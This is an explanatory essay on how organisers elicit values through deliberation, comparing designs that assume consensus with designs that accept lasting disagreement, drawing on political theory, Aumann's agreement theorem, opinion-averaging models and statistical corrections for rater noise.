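# Eliciting values through deliberation: designs that assume consensus and designs that accept conflict

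## Two ways to design a discussion about values

Value elicitation means finding out what matters to people by asking them, observing them or having them discuss it. Local councils do this before building a road, health services before deciding which medicines to fund, and social scientists when a definition depends on a judgement, such as where to draw a poverty line. In deliberation, participants hear information and one another's reasons before giving their views.

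The organiser of a deliberation has to assume something about how it will end. In a consensus-assuming model, the organiser assumes that good discussion can uncover or build agreement among participants. In a conflict-accepting model, the organiser assumes that some disagreement will remain even after good discussion, and must record it and decide how to handle it.

The assumption of consensus can go unnoticed in the wording of a study's aim. In *Deliberative research as a tool to make value judgements*, Burchardt (2014) says the purpose of deliberation in research is to uncover the public's "informed, considered and collective view on a normative question", meaning a question about what ought to be. The word "collective" implies that there is one view to uncover. An earlier version of the paper, Burchardt (2012), lists other assumptions in deliberative designs, including that facts separate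 cleanly from values and that participants are essentially similar. Burchardt recommends that researchers be open about such choices at every stage.

### One road, two meetings

The Bloomfield Track is a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. Its stated purpose is to serve an isolated community, but tourists use it more than the community does. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer list five options for the road, from most vehicle access to least: seal it with bitumen, cover it with gravel, stabilise the steep slopes, leave it as a four-wheel-drive track, or close it. Suppose the local council calls a public meeting to discuss them.

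A council that assumes consensus could follow MIT's *A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, a proposed replacement for Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of motions and votes. A trained facilitator opens by asking whether anyone can suggest a way forward that meets all the interests voiced so far. The group then keeps revising a single draft without recording who proposed each change, because a proposal with a known owner attracts counter-proposals. Towards the end, the facilitator asks whether anyone can't live with the latest version. Anyone who can't has to offer an improvement that still meets everyone else's interests. When there are no more objections, the meeting ends and the council receives a single recommendation, such as stabilising the slopes and limiting the number of tourist vehicles.

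A conflict-accepting meeting could instead open by asking participants what they would lose if the road stayed, what they would lose if it closed, and where they think their neighbours are wrong. Participants may be reluctant to disagree openly, as van de Kerkhof (2006) observes in *A dialogue approach to enhance learning for sustainability*, a study of a Dutch dialogue on climate policy. The facilitator therefore has to actively help them exchange conflicting arguments. A recorder writes down each position separately, in words its holders accept, with their reasons and the number of people who hold it. The meeting can stop once no new positions or reasons are coming up and everyone recognises their own view in the record, even if nobody has changed their mind. The council receives a set of positions, and someone still has to choose among them.

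The council therefore learns different things from the two designs. The single recommendation shows only what people will accept. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of a mediated dispute in which environmentalists accept "responsible development", though it is not their first choice, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. MIT's own measure of success allows for such compromises. The parties should do better than they would with no agreement, but few of them will get everything they want. The problem is that a reader of the final text may mistake acceptance for enthusiasm.

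The MIT guide illustrates the case against ending with a vote by describing a few dozen people at a community centre who are upset about a new local policy and put an experienced moderator in charge. The moderator insists on motions and seconds. People who don't know the rules fall silent, many leave, and after an hour or so those who remain pass a proposal by 55 percent to 45. That is a fair picture of a bad meeting, but most of the damage comes from the procedure before the vote. A facilitator could get everyone in the room to speak and still end with a vote.

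The real track went before a citizens' jury, a small panel of members of the public who study and discuss an issue. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors. By the end, seven favoured closing the track. Discussion had moved the jurors a long way towards one end of the range, away from the compromises in the middle, but they were still divided. A facilitator bound to consensus would have had to continue the discussion, find a text the other five could accept, or report failure. Under a conflict-accepting design, a vote of seven to five for closure, reported with the jurors' reasons, is a usable result.

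### What people disagree about when they disagree about a road

Four words need fixing before the two designs can be compared properly: value, belief, preference and interest.

*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) separates two common senses of "value". Economists use the word for the measurable strength of someone's preference for a good, shown by what the person would give up to get it. In the other sense, the one meant here, a value is a principle or standard that people hold to be good or right and that can justify a course of action. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), a paper on citizen participation, adds the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is to treat it as a source of reasons when it is relevant, so a person who values privacy will weigh a proposal's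 effect on privacy.

A belief, in this setting, is a view about what an action will do to the things people value. A preference is a ranking of the options. Dryzek and Niemeyer treat preferences as the product of values and beliefs, and sort the views about the Bloomfield Track accordingly:

| Group | Value | Belief | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs come first | The road will benefit the community | Keep the road |
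| Preservationists | The environment's needs come first | The road will harm the environment | Close the road |
| Optimists | The environment comes first, though the community matters too | The road will benefit the environment | Keep the road |

The Optimists hold their belief because they think tourism could raise the region's profile and spread concern for its environment. Preservationists and Optimists put the same value first but want opposite things because they disagree about a factual question, what tourism does to the forest. Good evidence on that question might bring them together. Pragmatists and Optimists want the same thing for different reasons, so the same evidence could split them. If it showed serious damage, the Optimists would have grounds to switch sides, while the Pragmatists might well keep their position. A show of hands on whether to keep or close the road would not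 reveal the groups' reasons or how evidence might change their positions.

Interests are harder to define. MIT defines them as the needs or reasons behind a person's stated demands. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge defines them as what people would prefer if they had all the relevant information, including information about the others involved. By that definition, people can be mistaken about their own interests. Mansbridge's example is workers who think their interests match their employer's until discussion reveals facts that suggest otherwise. In such cases, good deliberation increases conflict, and a facilitator who measured success by agreement would count it as a failure.

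People's preferences can also clash when their interests are compatible. Mansbridge retells a story from Mary Parker Follett, an early twentieth-century writer on politics and management, about two people in a library. One wants the window open for cooler air, and the other wants it shut to avoid a draught, so they open a window in the next room. Consensus building works best in cases like this, and its practitioners have good reason to look for them. In the road example, though, a tour operator and a resident who dislikes the traffic could share every value and every belief about the forest and still have opposed interests, because the operator gains from each extra vehicle and the resident loses.

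*Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks* (2017) sorts group problems by how far participants' beliefs conflict and how far their preferences do. Its "preferences" include people's goals, so the word is broader there than in the table. People need to argue about evidence when only their beliefs conflict, and to negotiate, usually with some compromise, when only their preferences do. Deliberation typically involves both conflicts at once, and participants often cannot tell whether goals or beliefs divide them. Some also have an incentive to misrepresent what they think.

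### Discussing and counting

The usual alternative to deliberation is aggregation, which means collecting each person's view separately and combining them by a rule, as in a survey or a vote. Health economists, for example, ask large samples of people how much they would pay for a treatment, or which of two patients should get it, and add up the answers.

Baker and colleagues compare aggregation with deliberation. Aggregation can reach a large and representative sample, generally gives every answer equal weight, and always yields a result. But averages hide the spread of views, surveys count ill-informed answers along with careful ones, and when one option wins narrowly, the method offers no justification for overruling a large minority. Unlike aggregation, deliberation gives participants information, reasons and the chance to change their minds, but careful exchange needs a small group,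 which may leave out views that matter. Baker and colleagues also found a lack of clear accounts of how deliberating groups arrive at their collective recommendations, which is a problem for a method whose authority rests on reasoning.

Deliberation and aggregation correspond only loosely to the consensus and conflict models, though some theorists have written as if the pairs matched. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote Iris Marion Young, a critic of the consensus ideal: "The goal of deliberation is to arrive at consensus." *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on how discussion changes opinions, defines deliberation as a serious and even-handed weighing of the merits, which may or may not end in agreement. In a companion article, *Making a difference* (2006), Van de Kerkhof uses "deliberation" as the name for the alternative to consensus building. Mansbridge points out that a group about to vote also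 needs discussion, if only to find out what the vote is about.

Philosophers disagree about whether full agreement is the right ideal. Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls seek terms that everyone could accept, while Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict is permanent. A design that accepts conflict does not rule out agreement. Participants who cannot agree on how to rank their values may still reach meta-consensus, which is agreement that the rival values are legitimate.

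### Mansbridge's two democracies

Mansbridge drew an early version of this contrast in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980). The book grew out of her experience in several small "participatory democracies" of the late 1960s, groups whose members tried to run them as equals. Struggles over equality left each group in disarray. Looking for more successful cases, she interviewed more than a hundred people in a Vermont town with 350 adult residents and a crisis centre with 41 paid employees.

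In excerpts reprinted by the Context Institute, Mansbridge describes two conceptions of democracy that people rarely tell apart. Unitary democracy assumes that citizens have a common interest. They meet face to face, treat each other with equal respect, and reason together until they agree on the best answer. Adversary democracy assumes that citizens' interests conflict. They elect representatives and decide by majority rule, with one vote per person.

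Each set of procedures makes sense only under its own assumption, and equal power is the clearest example. Mansbridge argues that people want equal power chiefly to protect their interests. If everyone's interests really are the same, a strong leader who acts in their own interest will also serve everyone else's, so equal power matters less. The participatory groups shared many interests, but out of habits learned in adversary politics they refused to empower any leader, and they did worse as a result.

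The opposite error is to use unitary procedures where interests diverge. Mansbridge found that groups accustomed to consensus have trouble admitting that a conflict exists, so they cannot use the ordinary remedies of bargaining, taking turns or voting. They end up keeping the status quo or quietly forcing the minority to go along. Even in the town and the crisis centre, where interests were largely common, inequalities followed familiar lines of class, gender, race and length of residence, and fear of conflict biased decisions, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Jane J. Mansbridge*. *Beyond Adversary Democracy* is based on two small organisations, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but a later paper, *Participation Beyond Consensus?* (2017), reports something similar in a different setting. It draws on its authors' own involvement in consensus conferences, where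 lay panels assess a technology, and in a related format, and concludes that the strong appeal to consensus made disagreement seem illegitimate.

Mansbridge is nearly as critical of adversary democracy. It protects a minority's interests poorly because the minority can lose every vote, and a system that only adds up selfish desires does nothing to change them. She calls the idea close to "moral bankruptcy". She concludes that each form suits a different context, that larger groups will need more adversary procedure because they contain more conflict, and that no group is purely one type.

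### Processes that mix the two

The two models are ends of a range, and many real processes fall between them. Even committed consensus builders seldom insist on unanimity. MIT advises settling for overwhelming agreement, since a rule that lets one holdout block everything invites blackmail. It also recommends that meeting summaries record points of disagreement as well as agreement. *Striving for Unanimity* (Kaner, 2014), a chapter of a facilitators' handbook, treats consensus as the process of thinking together and leaves open the rule for making the final decision. The Seva Foundation requires "unanimity minus one", and some chapters of the Green Party require 80 percent.

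Deliberative Polling mixes the models differently. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988, and organisers have since run it more than 150 times. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random sample answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend with balanced briefing papers, small-group discussions and competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent. Discussion changed many participants' views, but nobody had to agree to a joint position on aid, and the result still shows the 22 percent who did not support it.

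Other designs use the methods in sequence. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) mentions deliberating and then voting, or deliberating, voting and deliberating again. Mansbridge's later work sets out a longer sequence for groups with both common and conflicting interests. People in similar positions first talk among themselves to work out their interests. Then everyone meets to look for common ground and clarify the conflicts. They negotiate over the remaining conflicts and vote on any they cannot settle. Mansbridge warns that the stages overlap in practice, and that bargaining often starts during the main discussion.

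The sequence is demanding for participants. Mansbridge noted in 1980 that it is "hard to be selfish now and selfless ten minutes later", and that frequent use of adversary procedures erodes the habits that help people find a common interest. *Deliberative Distortions?* also acknowledges that having to reach a collective decision may change how discussion affects people's views. If an organiser plans a vote for the end of the evening, some participants may campaign from the start.

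## What would have to hold for discussion to end in agreement

An organiser who assumes consensus needs a reason to think that more or better discussion would lead people to agree. Philosophers have given several reasons. Mathematicians and economists have separately worked out conditions under which people who keep exchanging opinions must converge, and their results help show how much the philosophers' arguments have to assume.

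### Habermas, Cohen and Rawls

Google DeepMind researchers named the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argues that a law is legitimate only if it can win the agreement of all citizens in a properly constituted debate. To explain what kind of debate could make a law legitimate, he describes an ideal one, which he calls the "ideal speech situation".

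The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, lists the conditions for discussion to end in agreement, an ideal she then attacks. Everyone must have the same chance to speak, question others and open a debate. Everyone must be free to challenge the topic, the rules of the discussion and how the group applies them. No subject can be ruled out in advance, and anyone the decision would affect can claim a place. People must change their minds only because of better arguments, not pressure.

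Under these conditions, a proposal that serves only some people's interests should meet objections that its supporters cannot answer, leaving only proposals that are in everyone's interest. Habermas does not expect a real meeting to get that far, because people can never completely set aside their own interests. But he treats such obstacles as practical ones, and the ideal as a standard to aim for. An organiser who follows him will therefore see a failure to agree as a sign that the discussion fell short of the ideal. Such an organiser would conclude that the Bloomfield Track jury, which split seven to five, needed more time, better information or fairer chairing.

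The American philosopher Joshua Cohen used a similar idea as a test of democratic legitimacy. In a 1989 essay that Dryzek and Niemeyer call a classic statement, he held that a decision is legitimate exactly when it "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". He argued that participants should aim for a rationally motivated consensus, which means looking for reasons that will persuade everyone who is willing to act on the results of a free discussion.

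The test is whether people could agree, so a seven-to-five decision might pass if the losing five could have accepted it for good reasons, and a unanimous decision might fail if some people agreed out of fear. Cohen also conceded that even ideal discussion may not produce reasons everyone shares. The group then votes, though with three or more options, each one can lose to another by a majority. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) includes a passage where Cohen says that his model and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power. Neither model therefore predicts what will happen at a meeting where one tour operator employs a third of the people present.

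John Rawls made a narrower claim. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that citizens will keep their different religious and moral outlooks, and looked for agreement only on the principles behind society's basic institutions. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

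Dryzek and Niemeyer use the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example of people who support religious toleration for different reasons. A Christian follower of John Locke may support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, a secular follower of Locke because force cannot change what people believe, a Kantian because autonomy matters morally, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because ideas should compete freely.

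All four are liberals of some kind, though, and Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that the list could be much longer. Waldron himself thinks the four would mean different things by toleration and would recommend different actions in the disputes where people need the principle. The same problem can arise in a public meeting when everyone agrees to "responsible development" but nobody has said how many vehicles that allows. Even if Rawls succeeded completely, this would be of limited help to the council, since he leaves particular policies open to ordinary disagreement.

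### Objections from Berlin and Mouffe

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that basic values are plural and incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure one against another. One juror may care most about an undisturbed forest and another about whether a remote family can reach a doctor. If Berlin is right, both jurors could understand everything at stake, reason without error and still rank the two values differently. Better conditions of discussion would not bring them to agree, because there may be no better argument to find.

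People with incommensurable values can still agree. William Galston, a political theorist who follows Berlin, worked in government and found it "remarkable" how often departments with very different views managed to reach a decision. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre observed that ethicists who disagree about fundamental principles often agree about practical cases. Dryzek and Niemeyer, who report both points, add that most of MacIntyre's ethicists share a Western liberal tradition, so their differences are small by world standards. Even so, people can settle what to do about one road without first agreeing how much nature matters compared with access, which gives an organiser some reason to ask about the road rather than ask people to rank their values in general.

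Mouffe objects to the ideal of consensus itself. Her view, agonism, is that lasting conflict between legitimate opponents is a proper part of democracy. On this view, every consensus is "political and based on some form of exclusion" (Knops 2012, *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*). Choosing one course of action rules out others, and so excludes the interests of the groups they would have served. The danger is that people forget this and treat the result as simply what reason requires, which makes anyone who still objects look unreasonable.

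Mouffe also criticises Habermas and Rawls for neglecting passion and group identity, which she thinks drive politics at least as much as argument does. She wants institutions that turn enemies into adversaries who fight for their own position but accept their opponents' right to fight back. According to Electra's *Agonistic democracy and populism*, she still accepts that democracy needs consensus on the values that make it legitimate and on the institutions that embody them.

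Iris Marion Young raised a related objection that is easier to check at an actual meeting. She argued that appeals to the common good tend to favour the powerful, because their interests most easily pass for everyone's. Disadvantaged people have to put aside their particular concerns and the personal stories through which they often make their case.

Knops, a deliberative democrat, accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction, in which the act of making a claim conflicts with what it asserts. She argues that universal rational consensus is impossible, but presents her reasons for everyone to accept. Gürsözlü defends her, replying that the consensus she wants on democratic values is admittedly partial and open to challenge, so she never contradicts herself. Knops thinks this misses the point because her denial is still universal. Fives agrees with Knops about the contradiction but thinks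 that deliberative and agonistic theory cannot be combined. Knops does combine them, by making agonism a stage within deliberation in which participants look for whoever the current agreement leaves out and then try for a less partial one.

Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that both Mouffe and Young need some standard for which claims should be considered. Mouffe rejects differences that involve subordination, and Young asks people to turn selfish demands into appeals to justice. If the participants can share that standard, they have a form of meta-consensus even while they disagree about everything else.

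Knops's charge has force against the claim that full consensus is impossible in principle, but an organiser doesn't need that claim. The organiser need only accept that an agreement twelve people reach by the end of a weekend may well leave somebody out. But Mouffe moves too quickly from excluding options to excluding people. Closing the track rules out sealing it with bitumen, but nobody loses anything if no one inside or outside the room wanted it sealed. The organiser can investigate whether a particular consensus has excluded someone by finding out who wanted the rejected options and whether they had a chance to speak.

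### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly give different probabilities to an event, such as a coin landing heads. A prior is the probability a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability after that person has received some information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

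Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail also arrives at 2/3, so the other person can no longer infer the evidence from the number alone. The two must keep revising and announcing their numbers, and the theorem implies that they will do so until the numbers match.

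The proof starts with the whole set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides this set into parts, and in every part that person gives the event the same probability, q₁, because otherwise the posterior would not be common knowledge. The event's probability given the whole set is therefore also q₁. The same reasoning about the second person gives q₂. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given the whole set, so q₁ = q₂.

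Another of Aumann's examples shows that two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. There are four equally likely situations, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. The first person can tell only whether the truth is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d, and so always gives the event a probability of 1/2. The second can tell only whether d is true. If the truth is a, the second person gives a probability of 1/3, and each knows the other's answer.

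Speaking aloud changes this. Once the second person announces 1/3, both know the truth is not d. If the truth were c, the first person would now answer 0, so when the first person says 1/2, the second can rule out c too and also moves to 1/2.

This gives an organiser a reason to have participants discuss the facts. Preservationists and Optimists disagree about what tourism does to the forest, and if they began with the same prior, an honest exchange should bring their probabilities together. The theorem does not cover their values. A Pragmatist and a Preservationist could both put the chance of serious damage at 70 percent and still want opposite things, because they disagree about how bad the damage would be compared with leaving a community isolated.

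Someone who thinks moral claims are true or false could try to extend the theorem by giving a probability to "the forest matters more". Both people would then need the same prior about morality, which is close to assuming the agreement discussion was supposed to produce. Aumann wrote that, even in his own setting, reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not where the priors themselves differ innately.

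Factual disagreement can also persist after discussion. Aumann noted that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of bias. Harvey Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by the standard rule, that they update only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructed cases in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with a common prior agree to disagree. His examples of reasonable people who do so are scientists after decades of debate and jurors after a long trial. A facilitator should therefore be slow to conclude that participants who still differ about the facts are irrational.

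### Repeated averaging

A simpler model drops the requirement that people reason perfectly from evidence. Morris DeGroot (1974) devised it for experts who want to combine their probabilities into one, and it also works for single numerical estimates. In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own. For three people with opinions x₁, x₂ and x₃, the first person's next opinion is w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃. The weights, which add up to 1, represent how much the first person trusts each member of the group.

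Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later argued that reasonable people ought to do this. In their account, the weights express respect for other people's judgement. Someone who refuses to move at all gives everyone else a weight of zero, and so treats their judgement as worthless.

Suppose three residents are discussing how many tourist vehicles a day the Bloomfield Track should take, and begin at 20, 50 and 80. Each gives 0.6 of the weight to their own opinion and 0.2 to each of the others. The first resident's new figure is 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 38. The second stays at 50 and the third comes down to 62. Every further round leaves the outer two at 0.4 of their previous distance from 50, so after five rounds they are within a third of a vehicle of it. The outcome changes if some of them refuse to move:

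| Who is willing to move | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 38, 50, 62 | 45.2, 50, 54.8 | 50, 50, 50 |
| The first and second | 38, 50, 80 | 48.8, 53.6, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Only the second | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 |

If the third resident is the only one who never moves, the other two gradually move to 80, and both are at about 75 after ten rounds. If the first and third never move, they continue to disagree, and the second settles halfway between them, at 50. This would happen even if the second started at 10 or 90, because the two fixed opinions determine the result.

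*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the general condition for consensus. As long as everyone puts some weight on their own opinion, the group reaches consensus, whatever opinions people start with, exactly when at least one person's opinion reaches everyone else, directly or through others. A resident who listens to nobody can be that person, but two such residents with different opinions make agreement impossible.

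*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) models a group whose members meet at random. It shows that as long as the stubborn members disagree with each other, the other members' opinions keep fluctuating.

People can also be partly stubborn. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) describes an extension by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in which each person keeps some attachment to their first opinion. If the three residents give 0.2 of the weight in every round to their first opinion and 0.8 to the usual average, their opinions settle at roughly 41, 50 and 59. They are closer than when they started, but further rounds will not bring them to agreement.

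Real groups often stay divided. The psychologist Robert Abelson saw early on that models in which people average their opinions produce agreement too easily. Proskurnikov and Tempo call the survival of disagreement "Abelson's diversity puzzle" and list it as a central problem for the field.

Averaging is also a poor substitute for sharing evidence. In Aumann's coin example, suppose both people had tossed heads. Each would say 2/3, and averaging would keep the estimate at 2/3, although two heads together justify 3/4. Richard Bradley (2006), in *Reaching a consensus*, found a general tension of this kind between learning from other people's opinions by the rules of probability and meeting the conditions that theories of aggregation usually place on a consensus.

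It is unclear what averaging would mean for values. Two proposed limits on vehicles have a midpoint, but that midpoint, say 50 a day, may be too many for the forest and too few for the tour operator. Lehrer and Wagner's appeal to respect is also weaker here, because a resident can think a neighbour wise and well informed without treating the neighbour's priorities as evidence that their own are wrong.

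Even when a group converges, the process may have been unfair. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example of three people in a line, where the middle person hears both of the others and each end person hears only the middle one. All of them give equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. The middle person's starting opinion has 3/7 of the influence on the final consensus, and the others' have 2/7 each. This advantage comes from the middle person's position, not from better arguments. A seating plan or a talkative chair could have the same effect.

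Convergence also does not show that the group is right. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied averaging where there is a true answer and each person starts with an independent estimate that is correct on average. As the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. If everyone listens to one person, everyone adopts that person's error. How quickly the group agrees is unrelated to whether it is correct. When the third resident refuses to move, all three finish at 80, and a report of only the final figures would show a unanimous group.

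## Telling real disagreement from apparent disagreement before the process starts

Before choosing between the two designs, an organiser needs some idea of how much of the disagreement is real. Disagreement is only apparent if it would end once someone cleared up the wording, the facts, what people believe about their opponents, or mistakes in their answers. Real disagreement would remain, because it comes from different values or interests.

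A council that mistakes apparent disagreement for real disagreement may hold a vote on something a definition or a traffic count could have settled. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep explaining the issue to people who already understand it, or discard their answers as errors. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how AI developers discard answers in this way. Several people judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the developers keep only the majority's answer, although the dissenters may know most about that kind of speech. Some of the resulting systems wrongly flag posts in African American English.

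### Barring the disputed word

The philosopher William James told a story about people arguing over whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means.

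People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't depend on definitions. The facilitator bars the disputed word and its synonyms, then asks both sides to restate their disagreement. If they find a sentence they still dispute, and settling it would help settle the original argument, the disagreement is at least partly real. If they can't find one, the disagreement was probably verbal. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet, for example, will struggle to find anything else to disagree about once they can't say "planet".

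Suppose two residents disagree about whether the Bloomfield Track is "essential". One means that people could not reach a hospital without it, and the other means that local businesses would lose money. The facilitator can replace the word with "essential-1" and "essential-2" and ask both residents about each. They may agree that the track is essential only in the second sense, and then find a disagreement worth discussing about whether lost income is a good enough reason to keep the track open.

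The test also works on apparent agreement. If everyone endorses "responsible development", the facilitator should bar the phrase and ask how many vehicles a day each person has in mind.

Some disputes about words still matter. If the legal meaning of "public road" decides who pays for repairs, residents have good reason to argue over it. Philosophers also disagree about the test. Daniel Cohnitz describes a similar one, which checks whether a dispute persists after the parties have drawn every possible distinction between meanings. He notes that some philosophers reject its assumptions.

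Clearer definitions have had mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people searched political texts for arguments with an unstated part. As the researchers refined the instructions, agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that rise may have come from instructions that left less room for interpretation, rather than from people coming to see the texts the same way. By contrast, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to help people agree on which posts counted.

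### Facts, opponents and bargaining positions

To find out whether a disagreement depends on a fact, an organiser can ask people what they would want if the fact turned out either way. For example, the organiser can ask what should happen to the track if tourist traffic does the forest no lasting harm, and what should happen if it does serious harm. If two opponents agree on both answers, they disagree only about how traffic affects the forest, which is a question for an ecologist. People are only predicting what they would want, so the organiser should ask again once the evidence is in.

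People who share a value can also disagree about how to act on it. Buchs, Hassenforder and Meinard (2021), in *Adapting participatory processes to fine-tune conservation approaches in multiactor decision settings*, describe a French river area where everyone wanted to control invasive species. The anglers' representatives wanted to concentrate on animals such as the signal crayfish, and the local administration on plants such as Canadian goldenrod. The useful question for the group was which target would best serve their shared aim.

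Opponents can also be wrong about each other's views. In a 1995 study of Americans on opposite sides of the abortion debate, Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner, Andrew Ward and Lee Ross found that people overestimated how far apart the two sides were. An organiser can check for this by having people fill in a questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once as they expect a typical opponent to answer. Suppose the residents who want the track closed expect 80 percent of their opponents to want it sealed with bitumen, but only 15 percent do. Telling them so removes an imaginary dispute about bitumen, but the two sides still disagree about closing the track.

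Negotiators have a further problem, because people often make demands without giving their reasons. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advise negotiators to look past these demands, which they call positions, to the interests behind them. One of their examples is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping part, so no line on the map could satisfy both. But Egypt cared mainly about sovereignty and Israel about security. In the agreement that followed the 1978 Camp David talks, Egypt recovered the Sinai and agreed to demilitarise large parts of it.

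An organiser can test whether a disagreement is real by asking each side why it wants what it wants, then proposing something that meets all the reasons given. If a tour operator needs a track for dry-season bookings and a conservationist worries about erosion in the wet season, closing it in the wet season might suit both. If one of them still refuses, either that person has kept an interest back or the offer doesn't meet the interests they named. The organiser may learn which in a private conversation, and may also learn that the interests do conflict, which would make the disagreement real.

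### Asking the same question twice

People also give answers they don't mean because they misread the question, click the wrong box or get tired. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. A single round of answers mixes the two, but asking the same questions again can help separate them.

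Suppose a council asks residents whether the track should stay open, and each answer has a 10 percent chance of being the opposite of what the person usually thinks. Two residents who really agree will appear to differ if exactly one of their answers is reversed, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. Two who really disagree will appear to differ if neither or both of their answers are reversed, which happens 82 percent of the time.

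Now suppose the council compares every possible pair of residents and finds that 40 percent of pairs gave different answers. If d is the share of pairs who really disagree, then 0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.40, so d is about 0.34. Out of every 100 pairs:

| | Answers differ | Answers match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really disagree | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Really agree | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

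So errors create 12 false disagreements and hide 6 real ones. For the group as a whole, an observed split of about 72 to 28 implies a real split of about 78 to 22. The share of pairs that really disagree depends heavily on the error rate. It is 38 percent if answers flip 5 percent of the time, but only 22 percent if they flip 20 percent of the time.

The council can estimate the error rate by asking some residents the same question again later. Someone who slips 10 percent of the time will contradict their own earlier answer 18 percent of the time, just as two people who agree will contradict each other. If r is the rate at which people contradict themselves, the chance of a slip is (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2, which is 0.1 when r is 0.18.

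Gordon and colleagues built their "disagreement deconvolution" on this calculation. They wanted to estimate each person's primary answer, the one that person would give most often if they could consider the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. In one of their datasets, people had rated 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings. People contradicted themselves more on contested comments. Where 55 to 60 percent of raters gave the same answer, the self-contradiction rate was 29.1 percent, which implies that 17.6 percent of answers differed from the rater's primary answer. The method therefore uses a different error rate for each level of controversy.

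For a yes-or-no question, the correction subtracts the error rate from the observed share and divides the result by one minus twice the error rate. The council's minority of about 28 percent becomes (0.28 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 22 percent.

How much disagreement this removes depends on the task. When people rated the credibility of news articles, correction reduced the share of answers that differed from the majority's from about 51 percent to about 37 percent. When people rated web pages for adult content, the share fell only from 20.9 to 20.5 percent, so nearly all of that disagreement was real. The credibility data had no repeat answers, so Gordon and colleagues had to estimate the error rate from patterns in the answers of similar people, which is less reliable.

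They also checked the method on 2,662 cases where someone had rated the same comment at least three times, so that the person's usual answer was known. The correction closed 27 percent of the gap between the accuracy score from one answer per person and the score from people's usual answers. The method can't remove an error that everyone makes, such as misreading a badly worded question.

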